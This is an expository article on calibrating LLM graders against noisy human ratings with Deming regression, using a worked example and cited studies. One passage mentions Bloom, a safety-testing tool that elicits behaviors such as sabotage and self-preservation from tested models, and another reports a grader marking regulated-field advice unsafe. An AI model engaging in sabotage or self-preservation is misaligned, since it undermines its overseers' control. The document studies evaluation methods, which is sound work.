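# Calibrating an LLM grader against human raters when both make errors: Deming regression and the error-variance ratio

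## Two noisy scores for the same response

In a model-graded evaluation, a language model scores the outputs of AI systems, for example by rating how harmful each response is on a scale from 0 to 10. This model is called the grader, LLM judge or autograder. Evaluators usually check a grader against human ratings, but those contain errors too. Two raters often disagree about the same response, and one rater may score it differently a week later. Calibrating the grader means finding the line that relates its scores to the human scale. Ordinary least-squares regression treats the variable on the horizontal axis as free of error, so it makes the line too flat when that variable is a noisy human rating. Deming regression fits a straight line while allowing for error in both variables. It requires a value for the error-variance ratio λ (lambda), which is the variance of the grader's error divided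 by the variance of the human's error.

A small study of decompiled code illustrates the problem. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into C code that is hard to read. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had one language model rewrite such code and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the usefulness of the raw and rewritten versions from 1 to 5. A human volunteer who did not know the hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.77, and both raters preferred the rewritten code in nearly every pair. But the human's average rose 1.25 points, from 3.00 for raw code to 4.25 for rewritten code, while the grader's rose 3.45 points, from 1.30 to 4.75, a gain 2.8 times as large.

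One rater and 20 pairs cannot settle whose gap is right, and the volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering. When the volunteer scored four of the pairs again, only a quarter of the scores stayed the same, and the new scores differed from the earlier ones by 0.94 points on average. The volunteer and the grader differed by 1.20 points on a typical item, which is not much more, so differences on single items are weak evidence. The difference in gaps is more consistent. The grader's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four parts of the rubric, though on the other three parts it was only 1.1 to 2.25 times the volunteer's. Most of the disagreement was about the raw code, which the volunteer rated 1.70 points higher than the grader.

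### Checking a grader against people

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A large evaluation set has only the grader's scores, because people cannot rate everything. A much smaller calibration set has both grader scores and human labels. Evaluators use the small set to estimate how grader scores relate to human labels, then use that relation to correct results from the large set.

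Anthropic's safety-testing tool Bloom, for example, generates conversations meant to draw out a behavior such as sabotage or self-preservation. A grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed that behavior, and the main result is the share of transcripts scoring at least 7. To check the grader, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of eleven candidate models with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the labels, at 0.86.

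That correlation would be the same if Opus had scored every transcript two points lower, but the share reaching 7 could fall sharply. Gupta and colleagues also sorted scores into low, medium and high bands, and found that Opus and the human labels agreed best in the low and high bands. Bland and Altman (1986) had made the general point for medicine in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. If one caliper always reads twice what another reads, their readings correlate perfectly but can't be used interchangeably.

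Bland and Altman also reserved the word "calibration" for comparisons with known quantities. Nobody has a known quantity of harm, so calibrating a harm grader means comparing two imperfect instruments. Chen and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, which makes sense when the aim is to estimate the average human verdict. If the aim is the correct verdict, the same calculation is inadequate because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, it measures agreement with the annotator, errors included. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared graders with workers who had rated AI output on tasks from their own occupations. They treat those workers as target raters, whose judgment the grader should reproduce, without assuming that the ratings are objectively true.

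### The measurement model

Let T be the true score of a response: the value on the human scale that an error-free rating would give. Nobody observes T. Evaluators observe a human rating x and a grader's score y, and the model connects them in two lines:

x = T + u

y = α + βT + v

The human's error is u and the grader's is v. Both average zero over many responses, and in the basic model they are unrelated to T and to each other. The slope β (beta) is how many points the grader's expected score rises when the true score rises by one point. The grader compresses the human scale if β is below 1 and stretches it if β is above 1. The intercept α (alpha) is the grader's expected score for a response whose true score is 0. A grader with α = 0 and β = 1 is on the human scale, even if its scores are noisy.

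The first line has no intercept or slope of its own because T is defined on the human scale. This has a cost. Suppose that every rater scores dangerous chemistry answers, and everything else, one point too low. The human error then averages −1 instead of zero, yet the data look just like data from unbiased raters and slightly milder responses. In symbols, if all humans share a constant bias b, then x = T + b + u. Write T′ for T + b, and the grader's line becomes

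y = (α − βb) + βT′ + v.

The bias changes the intercept but not the slope. If people also compress the scale, so that their ratings move only c points for each point of real harm, a comparison with their ratings can recover β/c at best. A calibration study therefore measures a grader relative to a particular group of raters. More ratings from the same people would not show whether they are right about harm.

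Under this model, the 2.8 in the code study is an estimate of β. Averaging over 20 raw and 20 rewritten versions removes much of u and v, so the human gap estimates the difference in T, the grader's gap estimates β times that difference, and their ratio, 3.45/1.25 or 2.76, estimates β. The estimate is fragile. If the volunteer was generous to raw code in particular, the human errors did not average zero within that group, and the ratio is not the slope. A straight line this steep also cannot hold over the whole scale, because it would give a grader's score of about −1.5 to code that deserves a 2, and the lowest possible score is 1.

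### Four kinds of error

Severity is a rater's or grader's constant tendency to score high or low. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six graders whether a model's answers were safe. On questions in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one to mark most answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Human raters also differ in severity. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, although they ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

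In the model, α represents the grader's severity, but unless β is 1, the gap between the grader's expected score and the true score changes along the scale. The effect of human severity depends on how raters are assigned. One harsh rater who scores the whole calibration set shifts every x by the same amount, whereas differences in severity among many randomly assigned raters add to u as noise. Readers may also need to check whether "severe" means a tendency to give higher or lower scores. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use it for hate-speech raters with a high threshold, who are less likely to call a comment hateful.

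Replicate noise is the part of the error that changes when the same grader scores the same response again under the same conditions. Gupta and colleagues had several graders score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models hardly ever changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, especially in tests of self-preservation. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove random choice from its output, does not always eliminate the noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a grader at temperature zero compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times and reached the same verdict all ten times on only 40 of them.

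Item-specific error is an error that a grader repeats each time it grades a particular response. Statisticians call its effect equation error, because the responses would fall off the straight line even without replicate noise. Wording is a likely source. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the regulated-advice answers into five other languages, Haiku's safety verdicts on the versions of an answer matched only about 80% of the time. A grader misled by the Telugu version of an answer will probably be misled by it again. But some of those mismatches must be replicate noise, which a single pass cannot separate from item-specific error. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) comes closer to separating them. Rewording the safety policy in a grader's prompt, without changing its content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline jitter. An evaluator who always used the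 same wording would never notice those errors, because they would recur on every run.

Shared error occurs when two or more raters or graders err in the same direction on the same response. For example, a dangerous answer might have a true score of 7, but its calm, professional tone leads the human rater to give it a 4 and lowers the grader's score as well. The errors u and v are then both negative, and the two scores agree because both are too low. Agreement among graders cannot rule out shared error. The 23 language models in *StereoTales* (2026) differed less among themselves about the harmfulness of stereotypes than human annotators did, which might mean that the models are less noisy or that they make the same mistakes.

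Statisticians compare the sizes of such errors using variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve graders score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each and divided up the variance of the scores. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of it, disagreements between graders about particular essays for 14.3%, and replicate noise for 7.8%. The essays and their prompts accounted for nearly all the rest. The 14.3% includes more than item-specific error, since graders with different slopes also disagree more about some essays than about others. A mistake that all twelve graders made about an essay would count as a real feature of the essay, so the breakdown does not estimate fully shared error.

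### A running example

An invented set of responses, scored for harm from 0 to 10, makes the quantities concrete.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true score | mean of T | 5 |
| Variance of true scores | Var(T) | 4 |
| Variance of the human's error | Var(u) | 2 |
| Grader's intercept | α | 1 |
| Grader's slope | β | 0.8 |
| Variance of the grader's error | Var(v) | 0.5 |

The average human rating is 5, and the grader's average score is 1 + 0.8 × 5, also 5. An evaluator who compared only the averages would find no bias. Yet the grader's expected score is 2.6 for a response with a true score of 2, and 8.2 for one with a true score of 9. Mild responses score too high and serious ones too low, and the errors cancel in the mean. If a safety fix lowers true harm by 2 points, the grader's expected score will fall by only 1.6.

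The squeeze in the grader's scores is easy to see at a threshold. If the true scores and errors follow normal distributions, 6.7% of the responses have a true score of 8 or more, but the grader gives only 4.3% such a score. Single human ratings put 11% at 8 or more, because noise pushes some middling responses above the cutoff. A grader's mean can be close to the human mean even when its pass rate is not. Of Lyu and Thompson's 33 grader configurations, one based on the model GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the workers' average, only 0.12 points above it on a nine-point scale. Its scores were bunched near the cutoff for acceptable work, and it passed 17.3 percentage points more responses than the workers did.

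The spread of the scores does not reveal the slope directly either, because it mixes real differences with error. Under the model's assumptions,

Var(x) = Var(T) + Var(u) = 4 + 2 = 6

Var(y) = β²Var(T) + Var(v) = 2.56 + 0.5 = 3.06.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 2.45 for the human ratings and 1.75 for the grader's scores. Their ratio is 0.71, although the slope is 0.8. Covariance measures how two quantities move together: it is the average product of their distances from their respective means. The errors have no relation to T or to each other, so only the true scores contribute to it:

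Cov(x, y) = βVar(T) = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that is not error. It is 4/6, or 0.67, for the human ratings and 2.56/3.06, or 0.84, for the grader's scores. The grader is more reliable than the human raters, even though its scale is wrong. The correlation between x and y is 3.2/√(6 × 3.06), or 0.75, although the grader's expected score is an exact linear function of the true score. The correlation is below 1 because of attenuation, the shrinking of a slope or correlation caused by measurement error. Dividing 0.75 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives a corrected correlation of 1.

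The error-variance ratio λ is 0.5/2, or 0.25, so the variance of the grader's error is a quarter of the variance of the human's. In a real study, evaluators have to estimate λ. With one human rating and one grader's score per response, they can calculate the two means, the variances (6 and 3.06), and the covariance (3.2), but they don't observe the slope of 0.8 directly.

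## What ordinary regression gets wrong, and when it is the right tool

Evaluators with one human rating and one grader's score per response often start by plotting y against x and fitting a line by least squares. This method makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. The slope of that line is

Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = βVar(T)/(Var(T) + Var(u)) = β × the reliability of the human rating.

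In the running example, the fitted slope is 3.2/6, or 0.533, although the grader's true slope is 0.8. An evaluator who trusted the fitted line would expect a 2-point fall in true harm to lower the grader's score by 1.07 points instead of the correct 1.6.

### How noise in the human rating flattens the line

Some of the responses that the human rated 9 deserve a 9, but many deserve a 7 or 8 and got a 9 through error. If the scores follow normal distributions, the average true score of this group is 7.67. The human's error does not affect the grader, so the grader's average score for the group is 1 + 0.8 × 7.67, or 7.13. It would be 8.2 if every response deserved a 9. Responses that the human rated 1 have an average true score of 2.33, and the grader gives them 2.87 on average instead of 1.8, so a line through the two groups' averages is too flat.

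Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, shows the same thing in algebra. Replacing T by x − u in the grader's equation gives

y = α + βx + (v − βu).

Least squares recovers β only if the term in brackets is uncorrelated with x. But x contains u, so its covariance with that term is −βVar(u), which is −1.6 in the example. Dividing by the variance of x gives −0.267, the gap between 0.533 and 0.8. The grader's own error v doesn't contribute to the gap, because it scatters the points up and down without tilting the line. Collecting more responses doesn't close the gap either, because the estimate just settles more firmly on 0.533.

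The bias can be much larger than this. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken-language tests, reports a reliability of 0.371 for a single human rater and 0.979 for the raters' consensus. If a grader were exactly on the human scale and its errors were independent of the raters' errors, its fitted slope would be about 0.37 against a single rater and 0.98 against the consensus.

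Cornbleet and Gochman (1979), in *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis*, studied this bias in clinical chemistry, where laboratories compare methods of measuring the same substance. They found significant error in the slope once the standard deviation of a single x measurement exceeded 0.2 times the standard deviation of all the x values. At that ratio, error makes up 4% of the variance of x, so the slope is 4% too low. In the running example the ratio is √2/√6, or 0.58, and the slope is 33% too low. Cornbleet and Gochman also tried three methods that allow for error in x and found Deming's the most useful.

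Grader scores can cause the same problem when they are used as explanatory variables. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), an analysis of qualitative interviews, used LLM judges' scores for some of its explanatory variables. To check for attenuation, the researchers added noise to those variables, in amounts based on their reliability, and used the resulting change in the coefficients to extrapolate back to noise-free scores. Some response characteristics lost statistical significance, but relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor.

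With more than one explanatory variable, noise can also create effects that don't exist. Suppose an evaluator tests whether the grader penalizes long responses by regressing y on both the human rating and length. Length has a correlation of 0.5 with true harm, but no direct effect on the grader or the human. In the running example, the regression would still show the grader's score rising by 0.32 points for each standard deviation of length, because the human rating captures true harm imperfectly and length predicts some of what the rating misses. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, proved that in this situation the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the sample grows. Their simulations of 75 million datasets showed that even moderate samples and small measurement errors can inflate the false positive rate.

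One kind of error in x does not bias the slope. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives the example of a radon study that assigned an area's average exposure to people whose own exposure was unknown. Their true exposures scatter around the assigned value, whereas noisy measurements scatter around the true value. An evaluator could create a similar design by writing responses to fixed target levels of harm. If the true scores scatter randomly around the targets, regressing the grader's scores on the targets gives an unbiased slope.

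### Predicting a rating or comparing two scales

Evaluators can also run the regression the other way, with the human rating on the vertical axis. The slope of x on y is 3.2/3.06, or 1.046 human points per grader point. Inverting it gives 0.956 grader points per human point, compared with 0.533 from regressing y on x. The inverted slope is too steep as an estimate of β because this regression doesn't account for the grader's error, so the result is β divided by the grader's reliability. The product of the two regression slopes, 0.533 × 1.046, equals the squared correlation, 0.747². If neither score had error, that product would be 1 and the two lines would coincide.

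For predicting human ratings, though, 1.046 is the correct slope. If the grader gives a response an 8, the regression predicts a human rating of 5 + 1.046 × 3, or 8.14. Inverting the grader's true line gives (8 − 1)/0.8, or 8.75. Responses with a true score of 8.75 do receive an 8 on average, but many of the responses that receive an 8 were scored too high, and the true scores of all those responses average 8.14. Across the whole set, the mean squared error is 2.65 for the regression and 2.78 for the inverted line, so ordinary regression predicts slightly better even if the evaluator knows α and β exactly.

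*Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* calls ordinary least squares "rarely acceptable" because both measurements usually vary freely and contain error. That advice is sound for testing whether one scale stretches or compresses the other. It is too strong when an evaluator only wants to fill in missing human ratings and the calibration set is a random sample of the responses that need them.

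The prediction slope depends on the population as well as the grader. Suppose a new set of responses is more uniform, so the variance of T falls from 4 to 1. The covariance falls to 0.8 and the variance of y to 1.14, so the correct prediction slope becomes 0.702, even though the grader has not changed and β is still 0.8.

A shift in the average true score also biases the prediction line's estimates. Suppose a safer model's responses have a mean true score of 2 and the grader gives them an average of 2.6. The old prediction line converts that average to 2.49, while inverting the grader's true line gives 2. The prediction line pulls every estimate toward 5, the mean of the calibration set, so a true improvement of 3 points looks like 2.51. Comparing models by their average scores therefore requires β.

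Mixing up the two slopes can also lead to a wrong diagnosis of the grader. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) used GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for human ratings and built an artificial judge from them by multiplying each score by 0.85, then adding a curved term, a bonus for some wordy answers, and noise. Morandi regressed the reference scores on the judge's scores, got slopes of 0.84 to 0.86, and interpreted slopes well below 1 as compression by the judge. But the 0.85 multiplier is in judge points per reference point, while the fitted slope is in reference points per judge point. Without the noise or curve, a multiplier of 0.85 would give a fitted slope of 1/0.85, or 1.18. The reported correlation of 0.894 and the fitted slopes imply that this judge moved about 0.94 points per reference point, which is more than 0.85 because the curved term made it steeper. The noise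 then brought the fitted slope below 1.

Morandi also suggests monitoring this slope in production, and treats a value below about 0.3 as a sign that the grader no longer tracks human ratings. In the running example, the slope would fall to 0.25 if the variance of T fell to 0.2, even if the grader stayed the same. A low slope could therefore mean that the responses have become more alike.

Changes in precision cause similar problems. Luijken and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found that a prediction model built on precise measurements gives predictions that are too extreme when the new measurements are noisier. The same would happen if an evaluator averaged several gradings of each response for calibration but graded each response only once in production.

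Even in the right population, predicted ratings vary less than actual ones. In the running example, their standard deviation is 1.83, compared with 2.45 for human ratings and 2 for true scores. About 5% of the predictions reach 8, compared with 6.7% of the true scores. Lyu and Thompson calibrated their graders to workers' ratings, which cut the average bias to 0.003 points or less. But the share of calibrated scores that were at least 7 still differed from the workers' acceptance rate by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced this error to 0.1 percentage points or less. A constant that ignored the grader did too, so a correct overall rate is no evidence that the grader is informative. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, but each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance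 is noise in the workers' ratings.

Some calibration methods restore the spread by matching the two distributions, so that the grader's top 10% of scores map to the top 10% of human ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets. Its version of distribution matching reproduced the distribution of human ratings best, and its typical error on single items was within 0.01 points of the lowest. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after calibration, so calibration did not improve the ranking of the responses.

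Matching distributions does not recover β either. In the running example, it is equivalent to using the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.714, as the slope. Gillard points out that this estimate is correct only if λ equals β², and here λ is 0.25 while β² is 0.64. The method would also reproduce the noise in the human ratings, so it would put too many responses at 8 or more.

### Why paired single scores cannot settle the slope

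The basic model has six unknowns: the mean of T, α, β, and the variances of T, u and v. Two means, two variances and a covariance supply only five equations. An evaluator can choose a value for β and solve for the rest:

Var(T) = 3.2/β

Var(u) = 6 − 3.2/β

Var(v) = 3.06 − 3.2β

Because variances cannot be negative, the second equation rules out slopes below 0.533 and the third rules out slopes above 0.956. These limits are the two regression slopes from before. If the errors are independent, every slope between the limits fits the data perfectly. Shared error can put the true slope outside this range.

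| β | Var(T) | Var(u) | Var(v) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.533 | 6 | 0 | 1.35 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.56 | 2.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.956 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the human makes no errors and the grader compresses the scale to about half. In the bottom row, all the random error is the human's and the grader's scale nearly matches the human scale. If the true scores and errors are normally distributed, every row produces exactly the same distribution of paired scores. Brunner and Austin say that even an infinite number of cases would not reveal the parameters of such models.

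The lower limit of the range divided by the upper one equals the squared correlation, so the range is narrow when the correlation is high. This explains a rule of thumb from laboratory medicine. According to Westgard QC's *Points of Care in Using Statistics in Method-Comparison Studies* (1998), ordinary regression should be reliable at correlations of 0.99 or more and may be unreliable below 0.975. At 0.99 the limits are within 2% of each other, and at 0.975 within 5%. In the running example the lower limit is only 56% of the upper one.

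For low correlations, Westgard QC recommends averaging repeated measurements, covering a wider range, or switching to a method such as Deming regression. The wider range must come from responses whose true scores differ more. Keeping only the responses that the human rated very high or very low would raise the correlation, but the slope of y on x would still be 0.533. The slope matters less near the middle of the data because the line for every row of the table passes through the two means. The evaluator can therefore estimate the grader's bias at the average response without knowing β.

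Estimating β requires information from outside the pairs. One source is an instrumental variable, a third quantity w that is related to true harm but not to either error. The slope is then Cov(y, w)/Cov(x, w). The decompiled-code study's estimate of 2.76 used this method, with w recording whether the code was raw or rewritten. w cannot be derived from the ratings themselves. Gillard describes Abraham Wald's proposal to split the data into a lower and an upper half and draw a line through the two average points. If the split is by human rating, error affects which responses land in the upper half. In the running example with normal distributions, the slope is 0.533 again.

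If the true scores are not normally distributed, it can also be possible to find the slope without knowing λ. Suppose they are skewed, as they would be if most responses were harmless and a few were very harmful. Let dx and dy be the distances of x and y from their means. If the errors are independent of the true scores and of each other, the average of dx·dy² is β² times the third moment of T (the average cubed distance from its mean), and the average of dx²·dy is β times the same third moment. Dividing the first average by the second gives β.

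This estimate is fragile because both averages approach zero as the skew disappears, and because a few extreme responses dominate them. In simulations that Gillard reviews, estimators of this kind performed badly with 25 observations, although the best of them did well with 50. On a harm scale, a response with a true score of 0 can only be scored correctly or too high, so the error depends on the true score. A curved relation between the grader's scores and true harm would also change the skew of y, which would bias the estimated slope.

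A second, independent human rating of each response would let us directly estimate Var(u), the variance of the human rating error. Deming regression instead takes the error-variance ratio λ as given, which is enough to determine a single slope between the two limits.

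## How Deming regression uses the variance ratio

R. J. Adcock described the first version of the method in 1878, which assumed equally large errors in the two variables. C. H. Kummell extended it to other variance ratios a year later. The method attracted little notice until Koopmans revived it in 1936 and the statistician W. Edwards Deming included it in a 1943 book. According to SimplyAgree's *Errors-in-Variables Regression*, a guide to software for the statistical language R, the method took Deming's name because that book was popular. Clinical chemists adopted it to compare laboratory methods.

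### Fitting the line

Suppose an evaluator tries out a line with intercept α and slope β. Let r = y − α − βx be the vertical gap between a response's point and the line. An error in either score could have caused the gap. If the true score were T, the human's error would be x − T and the grader's would be y − α − βT. For each response, Deming regression finds the T that minimizes

(x − T)²/Var(u) + (y − α − βT)²/Var(v).

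Dividing by the variances means that a 1-point error counts for less if it comes from the noisier rater. Multiplying the whole expression by Var(v) doesn't move the minimum, and gives

λ(x − T)² + (y − α − βT)².

The fit therefore depends on the ratio of the two variances and not on their sizes. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives T = x + βr/(λ + β²). Substituting this back leaves λr²/(λ + β²) for each response. Since λ is fixed, the best line is the one that minimizes

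Σ (y − α − βx)²/(λ + β²).

In the running example, suppose the human gives a response a 9 and the grader gives it a 6. The correct line predicts a grader score of 8.2 from the human rating, so r is −2.2. The estimated true score is 9 − 0.8 × 2.2/0.89, or 7.02. The grader's expected score for that true score is 6.62. The method attributes an error of 1.98 points to the human and 0.62 to the grader because the human is noisier.

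Ordinary regression minimizes the same sum without the denominator. On the correct line, r equals v − βu and has variance Var(u)(λ + β²), which grows with β. Dividing by λ + β² keeps the fit from favoring lines that are too flat.

Minimizing over α puts the line through the two means, so α is the mean of y minus β times the mean of x. Write s_xx and s_yy for the variances of x and y in the data and s_xy for their covariance. The quantity left to minimize is

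(s_yy − 2βs_xy + β²s_xx)/(λ + β²),

and setting its derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation:

β²s_xy + β(λs_xx − s_yy) − λs_xy = 0.

The product of its two roots is −λ, so one is positive and the other negative. The root with the same sign as the covariance gives the minimum:

β = [s_yy − λs_xx + √((s_yy − λs_xx)² + 4λs_xy²)] / (2s_xy).

With λ = 0.25, s_yy − λs_xx is 3.06 − 1.5, or 1.56. The square root is √(2.4336 + 10.24), or 3.56, so the slope is (1.56 + 3.56)/6.4, or 0.8. The intercept is 5 − 0.8 × 5, or 1. The minimized quantity is 1.78/0.89, or 2, which is the variance of the human's error.

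The equations for the possible slopes, Var(u) = s_xx − s_xy/β and Var(v) = s_yy − βs_xy, give the same quadratic when Var(v) is set equal to λVar(u). Deming regression therefore picks, from all the slopes that fit the data perfectly, the one whose implied error variances have the ratio λ that the evaluator entered.

### What the method assumes

The grader's expected score must be a straight-line function of the true score. A grader that stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end has no single slope β to estimate. The grader's and the human raters' errors must each average zero at every true score. They must also be unrelated to each other, because the formula would treat shared error as a real difference between responses. Errors on different responses should be independent too, because five near-copies of one response, all misread in the same way, provide little more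 information than one.

The value of λ must also be correct. Because v includes every departure of the grader's score from the line, λ has to reflect item-specific error as well as replicate noise.

NCSS's *Deming Regression*, a software manual, also assumes that the errors are normally distributed, that their variances are constant or at least proportional to each other, and that the subjects are a random sample from a larger population. The slope estimate can still be accurate when all three assumptions fail. Manuilova (2013), in *Statistical methods for comparison of two inaccurate measurement procedures*, notes that matching means, variances and covariances gives the same estimate as maximum likelihood with normal errors, so the estimate is fairly robust when the errors are not normal. If the variances change along the scale, the estimate still converges on β as long as λ is the ratio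 of the average error variances in the calibration set.

Estimating the Deming slope doesn't require random sampling, because the formula is the same whether the true scores are random draws or fixed values. Evaluators can therefore choose responses from across the whole scale for a calibration set, as long as they don't use the ratings x and y to choose them. They can't do this when fitting a prediction line, because its slope depends on the population.

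Plotting the gaps r against the estimated true score can reveal a curve. Plotting them against the human rating x would introduce an artificial trend. In the running example, r has a correlation of −0.49 with x even though the model holds exactly, because a human rating that is too high raises x and lowers r. The plot against the estimated true score can't be used to check λ, because with normal data it would look equally clean for a wrong ratio.

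### The cost of a wrong ratio

The table shows how the results of the running example change with the ratio the evaluator enters. The last column gives the estimated fall in true harm if a safety fix lowers the grader's average by 1.6 points.

| Assumed λ | Fitted slope | Fitted intercept | Inferred fall in true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.22 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.800 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
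| 0.5 | 0.717 | 1.42 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0.641 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 2.05 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 2.19 | 2.84 |

Overestimating λ makes the line too flat and exaggerates the improvement, but a rough value of λ is still much better than none. Doubling λ lowers the slope by 10%, and halving it raises the slope by 8%, to 0.866. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.533, which is the limit as λ approaches infinity, so any overestimate of λ gives a slope closer to the truth.

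Some methods fix λ in advance. Orthogonal regression minimizes the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line, which is the same as setting λ to 1. This assumes that a typical grader error is as large as a typical human error. In the running example, that would be correct if x were the average of four independent human ratings, since averaging would cut the variance of the human error from 2 to 0.5, the same as the grader's.

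Orthogonal regression also depends on the units. Suppose the grader reports the same scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Its error variance becomes 50 and the correct λ becomes 25. With λ left at 1, the fitted slope is 9.48 grader points per human point, or 0.948 after converting back to the original scale, compared with 0.641 before the change of units. An evaluator who always accepts the default λ of 1 could therefore get almost any of the possible slopes by changing the grader's units.

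The geometric-mean line, whose slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations (0.714), avoids the problem with units. But it also assumes that λ equals s_yy/s_xx, which is true only if the two scores are equally reliable. Here s_yy/s_xx is 0.51, about twice the correct value of λ.

### Which way up is the ratio?

Software packages differ in which error variance they put on top. The R package valytics divides the variance of the y error by that of the x error, as in the formula above, according to its RDocumentation page. MedCalc's *Deming Regression* and NCSS do the reverse, as does the R package mcr, according to R Documentation's *Calculate Unweighted Deming Regression and Estimate Standard Errors*. Manuilova says that most books and papers put the y variance on top, but that Linnet, whose 1990s papers supplied the formulas for many of these programs, put the x variance on top.

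For the running example, the correct ratio to enter is 0.25 in valytics and 4 in the other three programs. Entering 0.25 in one of those three gives a slope of 0.563, almost as flat as the slope from ordinary regression. You can check how a program defines the ratio by entering a very large value. If the program returns the ordinary slope of y on x, the y error variance is in the numerator.

The ratio must also be a ratio of variances. The mcr page describes it only as a ratio of "measurement error", which a reader might take to mean standard deviations. Because the human's error has twice the standard deviation of the grader's, that reader would enter 2 instead of 4 and get a slope of 0.717. The valytics page recommends estimating λ as the squared ratio of the coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations divided by means. This works in the running example because both means are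 5. If the grader scored from 0 to 100, the calculation would still give 0.25 instead of the correct 25, and the slope would be 0.954 on the original scale.

### Why a narrow range makes the choice matter more

Linnet's 1998 simulations tested the effect of using the wrong ratio. According to Analyse-it's software guide *Deming regression*, the simulations showed that a default of 1 can be acceptable when the measurements cover a wide range compared with their errors. When the range is narrow, the estimates are biased and their standard errors are too small, so tests and confidence intervals lead to wrong conclusions.

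The running example shows the same pattern if the spread of true scores changes while the grader and the human stay the same.

| Var(T) | Slope with λ = 0.25 | Slope with λ = 1 | Range of possible slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.800 | 0.724 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.641 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.371 | 0.27 to 1.43 |

If the responses differ greatly in true harm, those differences cause most of the variation in both scores, and λ only determines how to divide the small remainder between the grader's errors and the human raters' errors. Errors account for most of the variation when the responses are similar in true harm. When Var(T), the variance in true harm, is 1, the evaluator can't tell whether the grader compresses or stretches the scale without knowing something about λ.

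An approximation shows what drives the bias. If an evaluator enters λ′ instead of λ, and the errors are small compared with the spread of true scores, the proportional error in the slope is about

[(λ − λ′)/(λ′ + β²)] × Var(u)/Var(T).

For λ′ = 1 and Var(T) = 9, this approximation gives an error of −10%, close to the actual −9.5%. For Var(T) = 4, it gives −23%, compared with an actual error of −20%, and for Var(T) = 1 it is far off. A calibration set of mostly borderline responses is the worst kind for estimating the slope, though an evaluator might choose one because those cases are the hardest.

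A wrong variance ratio can have little effect on the slope when the range is wide. In *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison*, Hawkins and Kraker (2025) compared an old vitamin D test on the x axis with a much more precise new one on the y axis. Earlier precision studies put the new test's error variance at between 1/31 and 1/12 of the old one's, depending on the vitamin D level. The slope was 1.105 (standard error 0.024) with those estimates, 1.086 with an assumed ratio of 1, and 1.096 with a rough guess of 1/25. The correlation between the tests was 0.948, compared with 0.75 in the running example, so even a ratio that was wrong by a factor of 12 or more moved the slope by less than one standard error. The effect was larger at a medical cutoff of 12 ng/mL on the old test, where the predicted reading on the new test was 9.3 with the earlier estimates, 9.9 with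 a ratio of 1, and 9.4 with the rough guess.

### Reporting slopes for several ratios

Evaluators who have only one score from each rater can report the slopes for a range of plausible ratios. In *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults*, Zambrano-Villacres, Verdugo Verdugo and colleagues (2026) did this for four ways of estimating body fat in 40 people. They had no repeated measurements and could not tell from their data which ratio was correct, so they ran Deming regressions with λ set to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 as a sensitivity analysis. The fitted relationships varied with λ.

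The study's published standard deviations and differences can be used to calculate how much the slope depends on λ for each pair of methods. The InBody, a device that passes a weak current through the body, has a correlation of about 0.78 with Carter, an estimate from skinfold thickness. The slope for the InBody against Carter falls from 2.13 at λ = 0.25 to 1.63 at λ = 4. The Omron, another electrical device, has a correlation of about 0.92 with the InBody, and its slope against the InBody falls only from 1.15 to 1.04 over the same range.

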